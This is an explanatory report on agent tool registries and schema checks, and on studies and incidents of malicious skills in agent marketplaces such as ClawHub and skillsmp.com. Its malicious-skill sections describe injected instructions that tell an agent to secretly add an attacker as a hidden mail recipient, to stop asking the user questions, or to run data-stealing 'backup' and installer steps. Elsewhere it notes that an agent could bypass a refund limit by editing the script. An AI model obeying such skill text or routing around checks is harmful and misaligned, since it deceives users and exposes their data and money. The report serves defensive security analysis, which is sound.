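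The record gives security as the reason: a faulty or compromised part of the program can't add a tool after requests begin. This protection covers only code that goes through the registry, and hostile code already running in the same process could do damage without registering a tool. Agent Platform considered the common pattern of a registry that stays open until the program seals it, but rejected it because the platform had no use for an open phase. It puts redeployment time at seconds, though redeployment would take longer at a company with a slow release process.

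If two tools have the same name, construction fails with an error that gives the name. Suppose one team adds `refund_order` with a limit of 50 euros, and another team already has a `refund_order` with no limit. If the registry kept whichever came last, the limit would depend on the order in which the program loaded its modules. Agent Platform rejected keeping the last tool, keeping the first, and logging a warning, because each would let the program start with one tool missing.

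zkit makes the opposite choice. In its registry, a second tool with the same name replaces the first, and the program can add and remove tools while it runs. An operator can also change a tool's description live, and the model receives the new text without a rebuild. The Go compiler has checked every function in such a host, yet the list of tools and the wording that guides the model can both change after the build. The Python library from Ding and Stevens allows similar changes and can disable a tool with a recorded reason, which hides it from the model.

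A middle course is to require explicit registration without fixing the set of tools. Spring AI's *Tool Calling* reports that version 2.0 of this Java framework no longer finds ordinary functions by name. The developer has to declare each one as a tool before it becomes callable.

A registry can be closed and still not validate calls. Agent Platform left input validation for a later decision, so its registry passes the model's input to tools without validating it, and each tool has to check its own.

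### The check at each call

When the model requests a refund, the host parses the request, looks up the tool by name, and checks the arguments before running any of the tool's code. In agent_sdk_tools, a tool that opts in to typed input never runs with arguments that fail conversion to the input type. The library returns the conversion error to the model as the tool's result, with an instruction to reread the schema and correct the call. The conversation continues, so the model can try again.

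Whether conversion catches a missing field depends on the language. Rust's usual JSON decoder reports an error if a required field is missing, but Go's standard decoder leaves a missing number at 0, so the author of a Go refund tool should test for that value. Before decoding the arguments, zkit repairs small formatting errors, such as trailing commas and missing closing brackets. This lets malformed calls from weaker models run, but a repaired call may differ from the one the model was writing. If the output for a refund of 3500 cents broke off after the first two digits, the repair could produce a valid call that refunds 35 cents.

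Some rules don't fit into a schema. A hundred refunds of 50 euros each satisfy the maximum of 5,000 cents per refund, but together they cost 5,000 euros. Quarkiverse's *Tool Guardrails* describes checks that run before and after a tool call and can apply business rules, limit how often an agent calls an expensive tool, and filter sensitive data from the result. A developer could stop the hundred small refunds by writing a guardrail that counts refunds per customer.

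OpenClaw can also compare a tool's result with a declared output schema when the call goes through its tool catalog. It refuses to run the tool if the schema is invalid. If the result doesn't match a valid schema, OpenClaw marks the call as failed, even though the tool has already run. If the tool issued a refund, the shop would have paid, but the model would receive an error and might try again. The payment function should therefore recognize a repeated request and refuse to pay twice.

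### Six faults in the refund example

The table compares the skill with two typed versions. One is an OpenClaw plugin built with `defineToolPlugin`. The other is part of the host's source code and uses a registry like Agent Platform's, with an added check of every call against the schema.

| Fault | Skill with a script | OpenClaw tool plugin | Typed tool in a fixed registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument type: "fifty" for the amount | At the call, when the script's `int()` fails | At the call if the model wrote it; at build if the developer's code did | At the call if the model wrote it; at build if the developer's code did |
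| Missing field: no amount | At the call, when the script stops | At the call; at build in the developer's code | At the call; at build in the developer's code |
| Duplicate name | Never as an error; the host picks one or lists both | When the plugin loads, if the name belongs to a built-in tool | At start; the program stops |
| Altered description | Never | Never | Never, but a change requires a new build |
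| Excessive amount: 900,000 cents | Never; the limit is only an instruction | At the call, through the schema's maximum | At the call, through the schema's maximum |
| Dishonest author | Never | Never | Never |

The build catches the developer's mistakes, which matter because a payment function that confuses two fields would do so for every customer. It catches none of the model's mistakes, but types help with those indirectly by giving the host a precise definition to check each call against.

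The skill does better than expected in the first two rows because its script contains a crude check, but that check is weaker than a schema. The script takes its arguments by position, so if the model swaps them and runs `refund.py 500 8812`, the script refunds 88.12 euros on order 500. In the typed version, each value is labeled with its field name, so the order of the values doesn't matter.

The skill's author could also add the limit to the script, which would change the fifth row to "at the call". The remaining difference is that an agent with a command line might get around the check by editing the script or calling `pay_back` itself, while an agent whose only route to the payment system is `refund_order` can't. That protection comes more from the short list of tools than from the types, since adding a well-typed `run_command` tool would remove it.

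None of these checks stops a dishonest author, who can write a payment tool that satisfies every type and still sends the money elsewhere. A fixed registry does limit who can add a tool to people who can change the host's source code or its dependencies.

### What researchers have measured

Experiments on typed tools mostly test schemas, and their main result is that a schema improves the form of a call much more than its content. Sigdel and Baral (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*. They described the same diagnostic tools to a model in prose, as schemas, and as schemas with detailed error messages. They generated all the descriptions from one source so that each contained the same information. Invalid calls fell from an average of 5.39 per run with prose to 3.72 with schemas, but valid but unproductive calls rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The total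 rose from 6.32 to 6.75, so the schemas mostly changed how the model failed.

The detailed error messages made no difference to these averages. The agent completed no task under any condition, so the experiment can't show whether schemas improve success. Sigdel and Baral present the work as a pilot. They used eight tasks and a single model with half a billion parameters, far smaller than the models in commercial agents.

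Other experiments enforce the schema while the model is writing. In constrained decoding, the software that runs the model blocks every token that would break the schema, so a complete output always has the right form. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that on a function-calling benchmark, this raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points and its share of correct calls by 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models in the test already wrote valid calls every time, and the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. Stronger models probably gain little for the same reason. The models differed more in recognizing when not to make a call, with accuracy between 46% and 91.5%, and a schema for arguments doesn't address that choice.

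Constrained decoding may make answers less accurate. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested small models on questions that required answers in a structured format. A hard schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the correct answers given without the schema were in a form that a program couldn't read, so the share of usable correct answers was nearly the same. However, the share of well-formed wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9%, and a host that checks only the form would accept them all.

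*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores form and content separately, which it describes as new. Its score for function calls gives half the credit for choosing the right function and half for including the required parameters, so a call that refunds the right order but the wrong amount would get full marks.

Strict validation can lower an agent's success rate when the model's calls don't match the schema. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) scored the same attempts twice, once with invalid calls rejected and once with each invalid call executed as the action it evidently stood for. Executing the invalid calls raised the success rate by up to 69 percentage points, for Qwen3-30B-A3B with a layout that merged the original tools. Models typically failed with that layout by calling a tool under its original name. In some other cases, rejecting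 the call and letting the model retry worked better, by up to 13 points. A developer who reorganizes a tool registry should therefore test it again with the actual model, even if the program compiles and every schema is correct.

None of these experiments compares a compiler-checked tool with the same tool unchecked, so they don't show how much build-time checking itself contributes to an agent's success. The strongest case for narrow types comes from an experiment on errors that schemas miss. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) changed one argument in an agent's call to a wrong value that still fitted the schema. The rate of wrong final results rose by 22.0 percentage points overall, and by 44.7 points when the altered call ran without an error. The tasks were synthetic, but the pattern makes sense because an error message gives the agent a reason to check its call.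 A maximum of 5,000 cents would produce such a message for a mistaken refund of 900,000 cents, but it would not catch a refund of 3,600 cents that should have been 3,500.

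## Malicious skills in public marketplaces

None of the checks in the refund example stops a dishonest author, so the safety of installing a stranger's skill depends partly on how many dishonest authors publish skills. Researchers who counted malicious skills in 2026 reported rates from 0.16% to about 17%. They studied different marketplaces at different times, defined "malicious" differently, and required different amounts of proof.

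A malicious skill is one whose author means to harm someone, such as an invoice skill that secretly sends the ledger to a stranger. A vulnerable skill has an honest author but contains a mistake someone else could exploit, such as an instruction to paste a password into a command. A powerful skill has the agent do things that could cause serious damage, such as running shell commands, even if its author is honest and made no mistakes. A scanner can flag any of these, so a large number of flags doesn't necessarily mean there are many attackers.

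### From 98,380 skills to 157

The most careful count comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two marketplaces, 73,193 from skillsmp.com and 25,187 from skills.rest. Both sites find skills by searching public GitHub repositories, and the researchers found that neither vetted what it listed.

They first scanned the files automatically. Software searched the scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords or that downloads a program and runs it. Instructions vary too much in wording for a simple search, so a language model also checked each SKILL.md for text that overrides the user, is hidden in comments or pushes the agent toward unsafe actions. This step flagged 4,287 skills, or 4.4%. A flag was only weak evidence that a skill was malicious, since a legitimate skill may also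 need to read an API key.

The researchers then ran all 4,287 skills in isolated containers and recorded network traffic, file access and calls to the operating system. Each container held fake credentials, and sending one to an outside server was strong evidence of theft. Each skill ran several times with different inputs, for up to 60 seconds, and 762 did at least one suspicious thing.

Two of the researchers independently reviewed those 762 skills, comparing what each one did with its description. They counted a skill as malicious only if both rated the evidence "probable" or better, and 157 qualified. Most of the other 605 were harmless security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defenses. The 157 malicious skills were 3.7% of all the flagged skills and 0.16% of the whole collection.

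### Stealing through code and steering through text

Liu and colleagues divide most of the 157 malicious skills into two types. The 110 "Data Thieves" download and run outside code, and most also collect passwords or keys. The 16 "Agent Hijackers" try to override the agent's other instructions and don't download code. Another eight skills do both, and the remaining 23 do neither.

In one code attack, a calculator skill has an ordinary description, but its script opens a connection that lets the attacker control the user's computer. Another attacker copied a legitimate skill for making presentations and added three lines that instruct the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploads the user's files. The copy was 98.3% identical to the original, so a quick comparison would probably miss the change.

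An email skill in the collection needs no script. It instructs the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient whenever a message goes to several people, without asking the user or mentioning it. The agent would send those copies with the mail tool it already has, so a sandbox that stopped the calculator's script wouldn't stop them. Another skill, for the chat service Slack, instructs the agent not to use its tool for asking the user questions, which gives the user one less chance to object.

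One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each impersonates a different brand, but all 85 share 26 identical lines. The publisher uses those lines to assure users that credentials are never transmitted, but each skill installs software from the attacker's server.

This one publisher affects nearly every statistic in the study. Liu and colleagues found that downloading code and overriding instructions occur together far less often than expected by chance, and concluded that attackers follow two separate strategies. But 83 of the 85 brand skills combine downloading code with collecting credentials, so the test counts one attacker's template dozens of times. Of the 72 malicious skills from everyone else, at most 35 download code. Both strategies clearly exist, but their proportions reflect this publisher more than attackers in general.

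The same problem affects a finding about where attacks are located. The researchers labeled 632 problems in the 157 skills and found 84.2% of them in SKILL.md and 8.5% in script files. The publisher of the brand skills accounts for 58.5% of those problems. A command in SKILL.md that downloads a program also counts toward that file's share, even though the program does the damage. The result is a good reason to inspect a skill's text as well as its scripts, but it doesn't show that 84% of attacks work by manipulating the model.

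### How firm the count is

Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills to the marketplaces. The maintainers had removed 147 by the time the researchers submitted their paper, and later removed or delisted the rest. The researchers treat this as independent confirmation, because maintainers also have user reports and download logs. The removals are weaker evidence than that, since the maintainers had received the researchers' evidence and could easily remove a listing without investigating it themselves. Delisting a skill leaves copies on users' computers and doesn't necessarily delete the GitHub repository that the listing points to.

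The study also compares its method's precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, with that of scanners that only read files. Liu and colleagues report 99.6% for their full method and at most 1.1% for Cisco's Skill Scanner, which mistook documentation examples and routine cleanup commands for attacks. The scanner's precision would reach 1.1% only if it had caught every malicious skill.

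These two figures exaggerate the difference, because half of the 300 skills in the test behind the 99.6% were malicious. A checker that caught every malicious skill and wrongly flagged one harmless skill in 200 would have a precision of about 99.5% on that test. On the full 98,380 skills, it would raise about 490 false alarms alongside 157 correct ones, for a precision of 24%. The test was also easy, since its harmless skills had no suspicious patterns and its malicious ones came from the set the same method had already confirmed. The 3.7% from the main study is a better guide to how much work pattern matching leaves for later checks.

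The study probably missed some malicious skills. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the flagged but unconfirmed skills and judged 1.9% of that sample to be attacks they had missed when using containers. If the same rate holds for all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, about 78 more skills are malicious, which would raise the overall rate from 0.16% to 0.24%.

In the same sample, 93.2% of the skills contained "dormant triggers", code or instructions that take effect only under conditions that the containers didn't create. Liu and colleagues call these skills dormant malware in one passage and potential threats in another. If all of them were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4%, but plenty of legitimate code also runs only on certain machines or at certain times. The researchers left these skills out of their count, so it is safest to read 0.16% as a minimum.

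### ClawHavoc

ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, had a much higher rate in early February, almost entirely because of one campaign. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Koi audited 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which it attributed to a campaign it named ClawHavoc. The audit covered every skill then on ClawHub, according to SC Media, and a Koi researcher carried it out with the help of an OpenClaw agent. According to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*, the attackers registered as developers there in late January. At that time, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish.

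The skills had useful-sounding names such as `solana-wallet-tracker` and `youtube-summarize-pro`. Their instructions listed a "prerequisite", and users who followed them installed Atomic Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. Malware installed this way doesn't have to be in the skill's folder, so someone who checked only the bundled scripts could have missed it.

A compiler would have found nothing either, because no typed function was involved. A fixed tool registry without a command line could have helped, since the agent would have had no way to install the program. The user could still have followed the instructions by hand.

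Security companies other than Koi also found similar malware. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, notes that Trend Micro separately confirmed that some ClawHub skills distributed Atomic Stealer. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, reported in *From Automation to Infection* (February 2, 2026) that it had detected hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills within a few days. They included programs for stealing data and for controlling a computer remotely.

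The size of the campaign is less certain. VPNCentral reports that by February 5 researchers had linked 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported another total, from the security company Acronis. These figures don't show a rise and then a fall, because Koi counted skills on ClawHub at one moment, while a count of everything certain accounts uploaded can include packages that ClawHub had already removed.

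### Why the rates differ so much

The security company Snyk also examined ClawHub in early February and found far fewer malicious skills than Koi did. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reports that Snyk scanned 3,984 skills automatically and then checked the flagged ones by hand. Snyk confirmed 76 as malicious, and at least eight of those were still available on ClawHub when the paper was published. It counted each combination of author and skill name once, however many versions it had, so a skill that an attacker republished under a new name was counted again.

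In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from skillsmp.com and ClawHub in July and August. A language model read each skill and scored how malicious its intent appeared, from 0 to 1. They classed 206 skills with scores of at least 0.70 as malicious and another 132 with scores of at least 0.50 as suspicious.

| Count | Marketplace and date | Skills examined | Malicious | Rate | How the researchers decided |
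|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skillsmp.com and skills.rest, January 2026 | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Pattern matching, test runs with decoy credentials, two reviewers |
| Snyk (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues) | Mainly ClawHub, February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Automated scan, then manual confirmation |
| Pandey and colleagues | skillsmp.com and ClawHub, July to August 2026 | 6,309 | 206 | 3.3% | Score from a language model, with human review of samples |
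| Koi (The Hacker News) | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Audit with an OpenClaw agent; 335 attributed to one campaign |

Single campaigns explain much of the difference between reported rates. Apart from the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's audit found six malicious skills in ClawHub, a rate of about 0.2%. That's close to the 0.16% from Liu and colleagues, although Koi may have been better at recognizing ClawHavoc than at finding other attacks. An attacker who generates hundreds of skills in a week can multiply the rate in a small marketplace, but the same number would raise it far less in a collection of 98,380.

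Koi also took its snapshot while ClawHavoc was under way, so one taken a month earlier or later could have looked very different. Unit 42 cites an even higher figure from Bitdefender, an antivirus company, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analyzed from the platform's first few weeks.

The choice of marketplace explains less of the variation in rates than the table suggests, because researchers have reported very different rates for the same site. On skillsmp.com, Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 of 73,193 skills as malicious, or 0.19%. Pandey and colleagues found some sign of a threat in 6.6% of their sample from that site, a rate 35 times as high. They sampled half a year later and left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, but they also used a broader definition and required less proof.

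The definition of "malicious" matters most for hacking tools. About a third of the skills with a threat signal in *Beyond Maliciousness* were openly published as offensive security tools, which a security team might install to test its own network. In the earlier study, reviewers decided that many skills of this kind were not malicious because they did what they advertised. The same skill could therefore count as malicious in one study but not in the other.

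The standard of proof also differs. Liu and colleagues had to observe suspicious behavior within 60 seconds, which excludes attacks that wait longer. Pandey and colleagues needed only a high enough score from a model. When they rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict, and most of those that changed had scored near a threshold. A skill that scores close to 0.70 may therefore be labeled malicious in one scan and suspicious in the next.

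Koi's and Snyk's counts are harder to reconcile, because both companies examined the same marketplace within days of each other. Snyk's researchers describe their collection as every skill that ClawHub had hosted up to February 3. If it included all 341 of Koi's skills and Koi judged them correctly, at least 8.6% of it was malicious, rather than Snyk's 1.9%. Manual confirmation may account for the gap. Snyk's automated check for suspicious downloads, which looks for things like fake prerequisites, flagged 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, or more than 400. Many ClawHavoc skills may have been among those that Snyk flagged but didn't confirm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that 76 is an undercount.

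Snyk's results also differ on how attacks work. All 76 confirmed skills contained malicious code patterns and 91% also contained prompt injection, whereas Liu and colleagues found an attempt to override instructions in only 24 of their 157. Snyk's category is wider, since it includes any hidden or deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose. One group had also generated more than 40 skills from a single pattern, so Snyk's percentages may depend just as heavily on one attacker.

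In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) analyzed a larger and more recent collection of 35,878 submitted skills. Even an exact count of the malicious ones wouldn't give a rate comparable to those in the table, because submissions aren't a random sample of any marketplace. People may be more likely to submit a skill that already worries them, or an automated service may submit everything it receives.

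Many of these figures come from companies that sell security products, including Snyk, Koi, Bitdefender and Acronis. Snyk's report recommends the company's own scanner, Snyk Agent Scan. These companies have a reason to emphasize the largest number available, though their findings may still be correct, and marketplaces can check them when the skills are named. Snyk reports that 13.4% of the skills it analyzed had at least one "critical" issue, seven times its rate of confirmed malicious skills. University researchers carried out the study with the lowest rate, and they published their detection software for others to run.

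### Vulnerable skills and powerful skills

Snyk's "critical" label covers signs of an active attack, such as malicious code or a suspicious download. Its lower levels come closer to measuring vulnerability, and 36.8% of the skills had at least one issue at those levels. About 7% of ClawHub's skills handled credentials carelessly, for example by putting an API key into a command where other programs might see it. Another 17.7% loaded outside content, such as web pages, where attackers can plant prompt injections. A news-summary skill has to read web pages, so a finding like this calls for care in how the agent uses the skill but doesn't justify banning its author.

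Pandey and colleagues measured power separately from intent. They inferred from each skill's files what it might have an agent do, and rated the possible damage on a separate scale. Installing a skill adds no new permissions, so they measured how much of the session's ambient authority the skill would use.

| Ability that the skill's files point to | Share of 6,309 skills |
|---|---|
| Running shell commands | 50% |
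| Reading files | 35% |
| Writing files | 31% |
| Sending data over the network | 31% |
| Accessing credentials | 13% |
| At least one elevated ability | 70% |

Most of these skills appear to be honest. Of the 1,621 rated high or critical for possible damage, 1,306 had a benign verdict. To check such verdicts, the researchers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no missed threats. From this they estimate that at most about 2.1% of the skills judged benign are malicious, or around 125 skills. Even if all 125 were among the 1,306, removing every malicious skill from a marketplace would leave most of the powerful ones in place.

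The agent also may not use an ability that appears in a skill's files. When Pandey and colleagues ran the skills in a sandbox, they saw shell commands in only about one in twelve. The true figure is probably higher, because a single run exercises only part of a skill. But for most skills the researchers didn't also run the agent without the skill, so they can't rule out that it would have used the shell anyway.

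Users can rarely learn about any of this from a skill's header. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header listed any tools in `allowed-tools`, the field that removes approval prompts in Claude Code. Of those 770, 59% listed less than their files could do. The omissions may not be deception, because the field doesn't limit a skill and an author loses little by leaving something out. Phone apps can't use a permission they haven't requested, and there researchers have found the opposite error: developers request more than they need.

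The shares in the table may not hold for whole marketplaces, because Pandey and colleagues chose skills mainly from the middle of the popularity range, and a single publisher contributed 266 of them. Most of the researchers work at a company, Metano Labs, and they keep the prompts and scoring rules private, so outsiders can't repeat the scan exactly. The main pattern would still hold despite considerable error, because powerful skills outnumber those with a malicious or suspicious verdict by about 13 to 1.

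### TrojanPony

In July 2026, an attacker began publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents, including ponytail and andrej-karpathy-skills, with malware inside the skill's folder. The security company AIR Security described the campaign in a November 26 post, which ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarizes in detail. The copies kept the functions of the originals, according to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), a Chinese news report, so a user who tried one would have seen it work.

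Each copy included the updater of the text editor Notepad++ under a different name. The updater is a genuine program with a valid digital signature, but it loads a library from its own folder, where the attacker had put a malicious one. The malicious library configured Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore several folders and then installed MopsStealer, which survives a restart and can download further components that steal credentials. One copy did this as soon as the user installed it, and another did it every time the agent used the skill's main function.

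The campaign got past the signals that a careful user might rely on. The updater's signature was valid but didn't cover the library beside it. On November 26, the marketplace skills.sh still listed one of the malicious skills, with passing results from three independent security audits.

AIR Security counted 487 public repositories that contained the malware. IT之家 gives a breakdown:

| Type of repository | Number |
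|---|---|
| Forks (copies of the malicious skills' repositories on GitHub) | 413 |
| Repositories connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 51 |
| Repositories that the attacker had hijacked from a real developer | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop apps | 3 |
| **Total** | **487** |

The number of different malicious skills is therefore far below 487. Anyone with a GitHub account can make a fork in seconds, and ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker used 50 bots to fork the fake game. The forks still matter because they kept the malware available after the attacker's original account disappeared. A marketplace or GitHub would have to find the copies as well as the first repository.

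The attacker added the malware to the 20 hijacked repositories using a developer's stolen access token, a key that allows a program to change the developer's repositories. One of those repositories had 3,300 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. ThreatRoundup advises users to install skills only from the original author and to be suspicious of any skill that contains a Windows program or library. Installing only from the original author would have protected people from the "improved" copies, but not from the hijacked repositories, where the malware came from the real author's account. Checking the skill's folder for Windows programs or libraries before installing would have worked in both cases.

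### Downloads and confirmed victims

Liu and colleagues, Snyk and Koi counted skills, and AIR Security counted repositories, so the counts above don't measure how many people were harmed. A single popular malicious skill could infect more computers than hundreds of unpopular ones.

Download counts and stars don't show how many people malicious skills have harmed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found malicious skills with substantial download counts, but they warn that attackers can inflate those counts. In TrojanPony, five malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and the researchers suspect that many were fake. Some downloads also come from security companies, which have to copy every skill in a marketplace to scan it. Real users may download a skill and never run it. A ClawHavoc skill did no harm until someone followed the installation step on a Mac.

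Marketplace download counts can also be too low, because they leave out people who copy a skill from a GitHub fork or receive the folder from a colleague by email.

For the same reason, the rates in the table don't measure a user's risk of infection. Someone who installed ten skills at random would have a 1.6% chance of getting at least one malicious skill at the lowest rate and a 72% chance at the highest. But people don't choose at random; they search for a name they know, which is why attackers imitate known names, or they pick something popular. Pandey and colleagues found that popularity offered little protection. On skillsmp.com, the share of skills with a threat signal was 5.8% in the least popular group and 6.6% in the most popular. On ClawHub, the share fell from 4.6% to 2.0%, so one in 50 of the most downloaded skills they examined was still suspect.

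Confirming that someone was a victim requires evidence from their side, such as an infected computer or a stolen key that somebody has used. The developer in the TrojanPony case is a confirmed victim because the attacker used the stolen token to change 20 repositories. But the theft doesn't by itself show that the attacker got the token through a malicious skill.

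## How well scanners catch bad skills, and what agents do with the rest

Few people review the skills on a marketplace before others install them. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tracked ClawHub as OpenClaw became popular and found that it grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days between March and June. In June, 77.86% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, so ClawHub clearly can't rely on its users to find problems. Of the skills with readable text, 85.06% showed signs of using powerful abilities, such as running shell commands, though the patterns used to detect these signs are broad (a web address can count as a sign of network access).

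Simple statistics about a skill don't help much either, so marketplaces depend heavily on scanners. Xiong and Zhang tested whether seven features, including downloads, stars and the number of files, were linked to a skill still being on ClawHub in July. No link held up after they accounted for each skill's creation date, and the link with downloads changed direction between snapshots. The test is weak evidence about safety because more than 97% of skills stayed listed, but the results are still a reason not to build a trust score from download counts.

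### What each kind of scanner can detect

Pattern rules look for fixed pieces of text or code, as in the first step of Liu and colleagues' count. They take little compute, and anyone can check why a rule matched, but a match doesn't show whether a suspicious command fits the skill's purpose. Some rules are also poor. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) ran a security scanner on their own library of 163 research skills, and one of the scanner's rules flagged 301 pairs of skills for having related descriptions. The rule responded to shared function words such as "and", and it flagged none of the 20 pairs whose descriptions were most alike.

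Malware engines compare files and web addresses with records of known malware. VirusTotal combines the results of about 70 such engines and reputation services. This matching works well for a skill that carries a known password stealer, but it wouldn't be much use against the email skill with the hidden recipient, which contains no malicious program to match.

A language-model judge reads the instructions and scripts together and checks whether they fit the advertised task. It's the only one of the three that can interpret the hidden-recipient instruction. But the judgment is often difficult because a legitimate skill may also copy messages to other people, and models differ on which skills they flag.

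All three usually examine a skill's files without running them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that none of the scanners it compared fully observes what an agent does with the skill. A scan result also covers only the version scanned.

### Scanners and human reviewers on ClawHub

ClawHub shows results from a language-model scanner, a set of pattern rules and VirusTotal. Xiong and Zhang found usable results from all three for 61,990 skills. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of them, or 38%. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but all three flagged only 446. Most flags were mild, and the language-model scanner labeled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious".

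Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right, so two reviewers labeled 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then settled their differences by discussion. The 180 came from a pool of 276 skills whose archived files exactly matched the current version on ClawHub, and the researchers weighted the results to represent that pool. The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, that a person should look into, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean the skill is malicious.

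| Scanner | Skills needing review that it flagged (sensitivity) | Other skills that it flagged (false-positive rate) | Its flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
| Pattern rules | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |

The reviewers also had concerns about 24.16% of the skills that no scanner had flagged. By these figures, about 107 of the 276 skills needed review, and the three scanners together found about 70 of them. The language model alone found about 65, so the pattern rules and VirusTotal added only four or five correct flags, along with about 20 false alarms.

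The 21.67% is not the share of malware that pattern rules catch. About 39% of the pool needed review, far more than the share of malicious skills in any of the marketplace counts, so many of the reviewers' concerns may have been about something other than malware, such as an honest author's careless handling of private data. That is probably part of the reason VirusTotal, which searches for malware, scored badly. The pool is also less than half a percent of ClawHub and contains only skills whose current version already existed in March.

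### Why scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on a similar snapshot of ClawHub from May 31, with 67,453 skills. They are from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, whose SkillSpector is the language-model scanner of the three. SkillSpector flagged 48.71% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.75% and the pattern rules 6.57%. Only 0.69% of the skills had flags from all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills had a flag from just one. They conclude that the scanners detect different risks.

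This result is partly due to SkillSpector flagging nearly half the marketplace. The other scanners flag so few skills that most of its flags can't overlap with theirs. Agreement is much higher as a share of the other scanners' flags, since SkillSpector also flagged 79% of the skills that the pattern rules flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged. Comparing VirusTotal with the pattern rules gives better evidence that scanners detect different risks, because these two flag similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common, about 11% of VirusTotal's total.

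The scanners also differ in which skills they flag. ClawHub gives each skill an overall verdict. Of the 206 skills in the snapshot with the verdict "malicious", VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of the 25,504 with the verdict "suspicious", SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. One "suspicious" skill, a controller for Roku televisions, came from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It did what it advertised but also accepted commands through the chat service Telegram, without properly explaining this or clearly limiting who could send them. Flagging such a skill is useful to a reviewer even though nobody meant any harm.

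These comparisons are partly circular, because the language model that produces ClawHub's overall verdict receives the scanner results as part of its input. VirusTotal's 150 may therefore partly reflect how much weight the model gives to a VirusTotal detection. The model also classified 50 skills as malicious that no scanner had flagged, based on other information such as where they came from.

Scanners can also disagree about how serious a problem is, or what to call it. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for sending voice messages that gives a script an access token as part of a command. Snyk's scanner rated this high severity and recommended blocking the skill. SkillSpector reported missing user warnings, which it rated medium severity, and passed the skill. Two other scanners, from Socket and Agent Trust Hub, passed it without reporting the token.

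Gao and colleagues translated the reports of several scanners into a common list of attack methods, then counted each method once per skill. Only one scanner had reported the method in 79.9% of cases across 386 marketplace skills, and in 82.4% across 317 malicious skills. These figures probably overstate the disagreement, because the translation can count one problem as two methods. In one malicious skill, two scanners flagged the same installation command, but one report was translated as "dependency manipulation" and the other as "code execution".

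Gao and colleagues warn that several scanners may pass a skill because they share a blind spot, so their passing results aren't independent evidence. This can matter in practice, as when the TrojanPony skill passed three audits on skills.sh.

### Tests with known malicious skills

To measure how many attacks a scanner misses, researchers need skills they already know are malicious. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,944 of them. A language model made 3,214 by adding attacks to normal skills, and each of these passed a check in a sandbox. Another 703 came from real attacks, and 27 from the test files of existing scanners. For comparison, the researchers used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they treated as benign. The table shows results for six of the 12 scanner configurations they tested.

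| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full | Pattern rules and language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, full | Pattern rules and language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | Pattern rules | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Pattern rules | 28.7% | 2.1% |
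| VirusTotal | Malware engines | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Attacks written as instructions were harder to catch than attacks in code. Cisco's pattern rules caught 46.9% of the code attacks but 18.7% of the instruction attacks. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% and 74.8% respectively, while Sentry's full scanner caught more than 97% of both. The test may favor AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's full scanner, because both ran on GPT-5.4-mini, which also helped decide which generated attacks to include. VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate may also be an underestimate, because the benign skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

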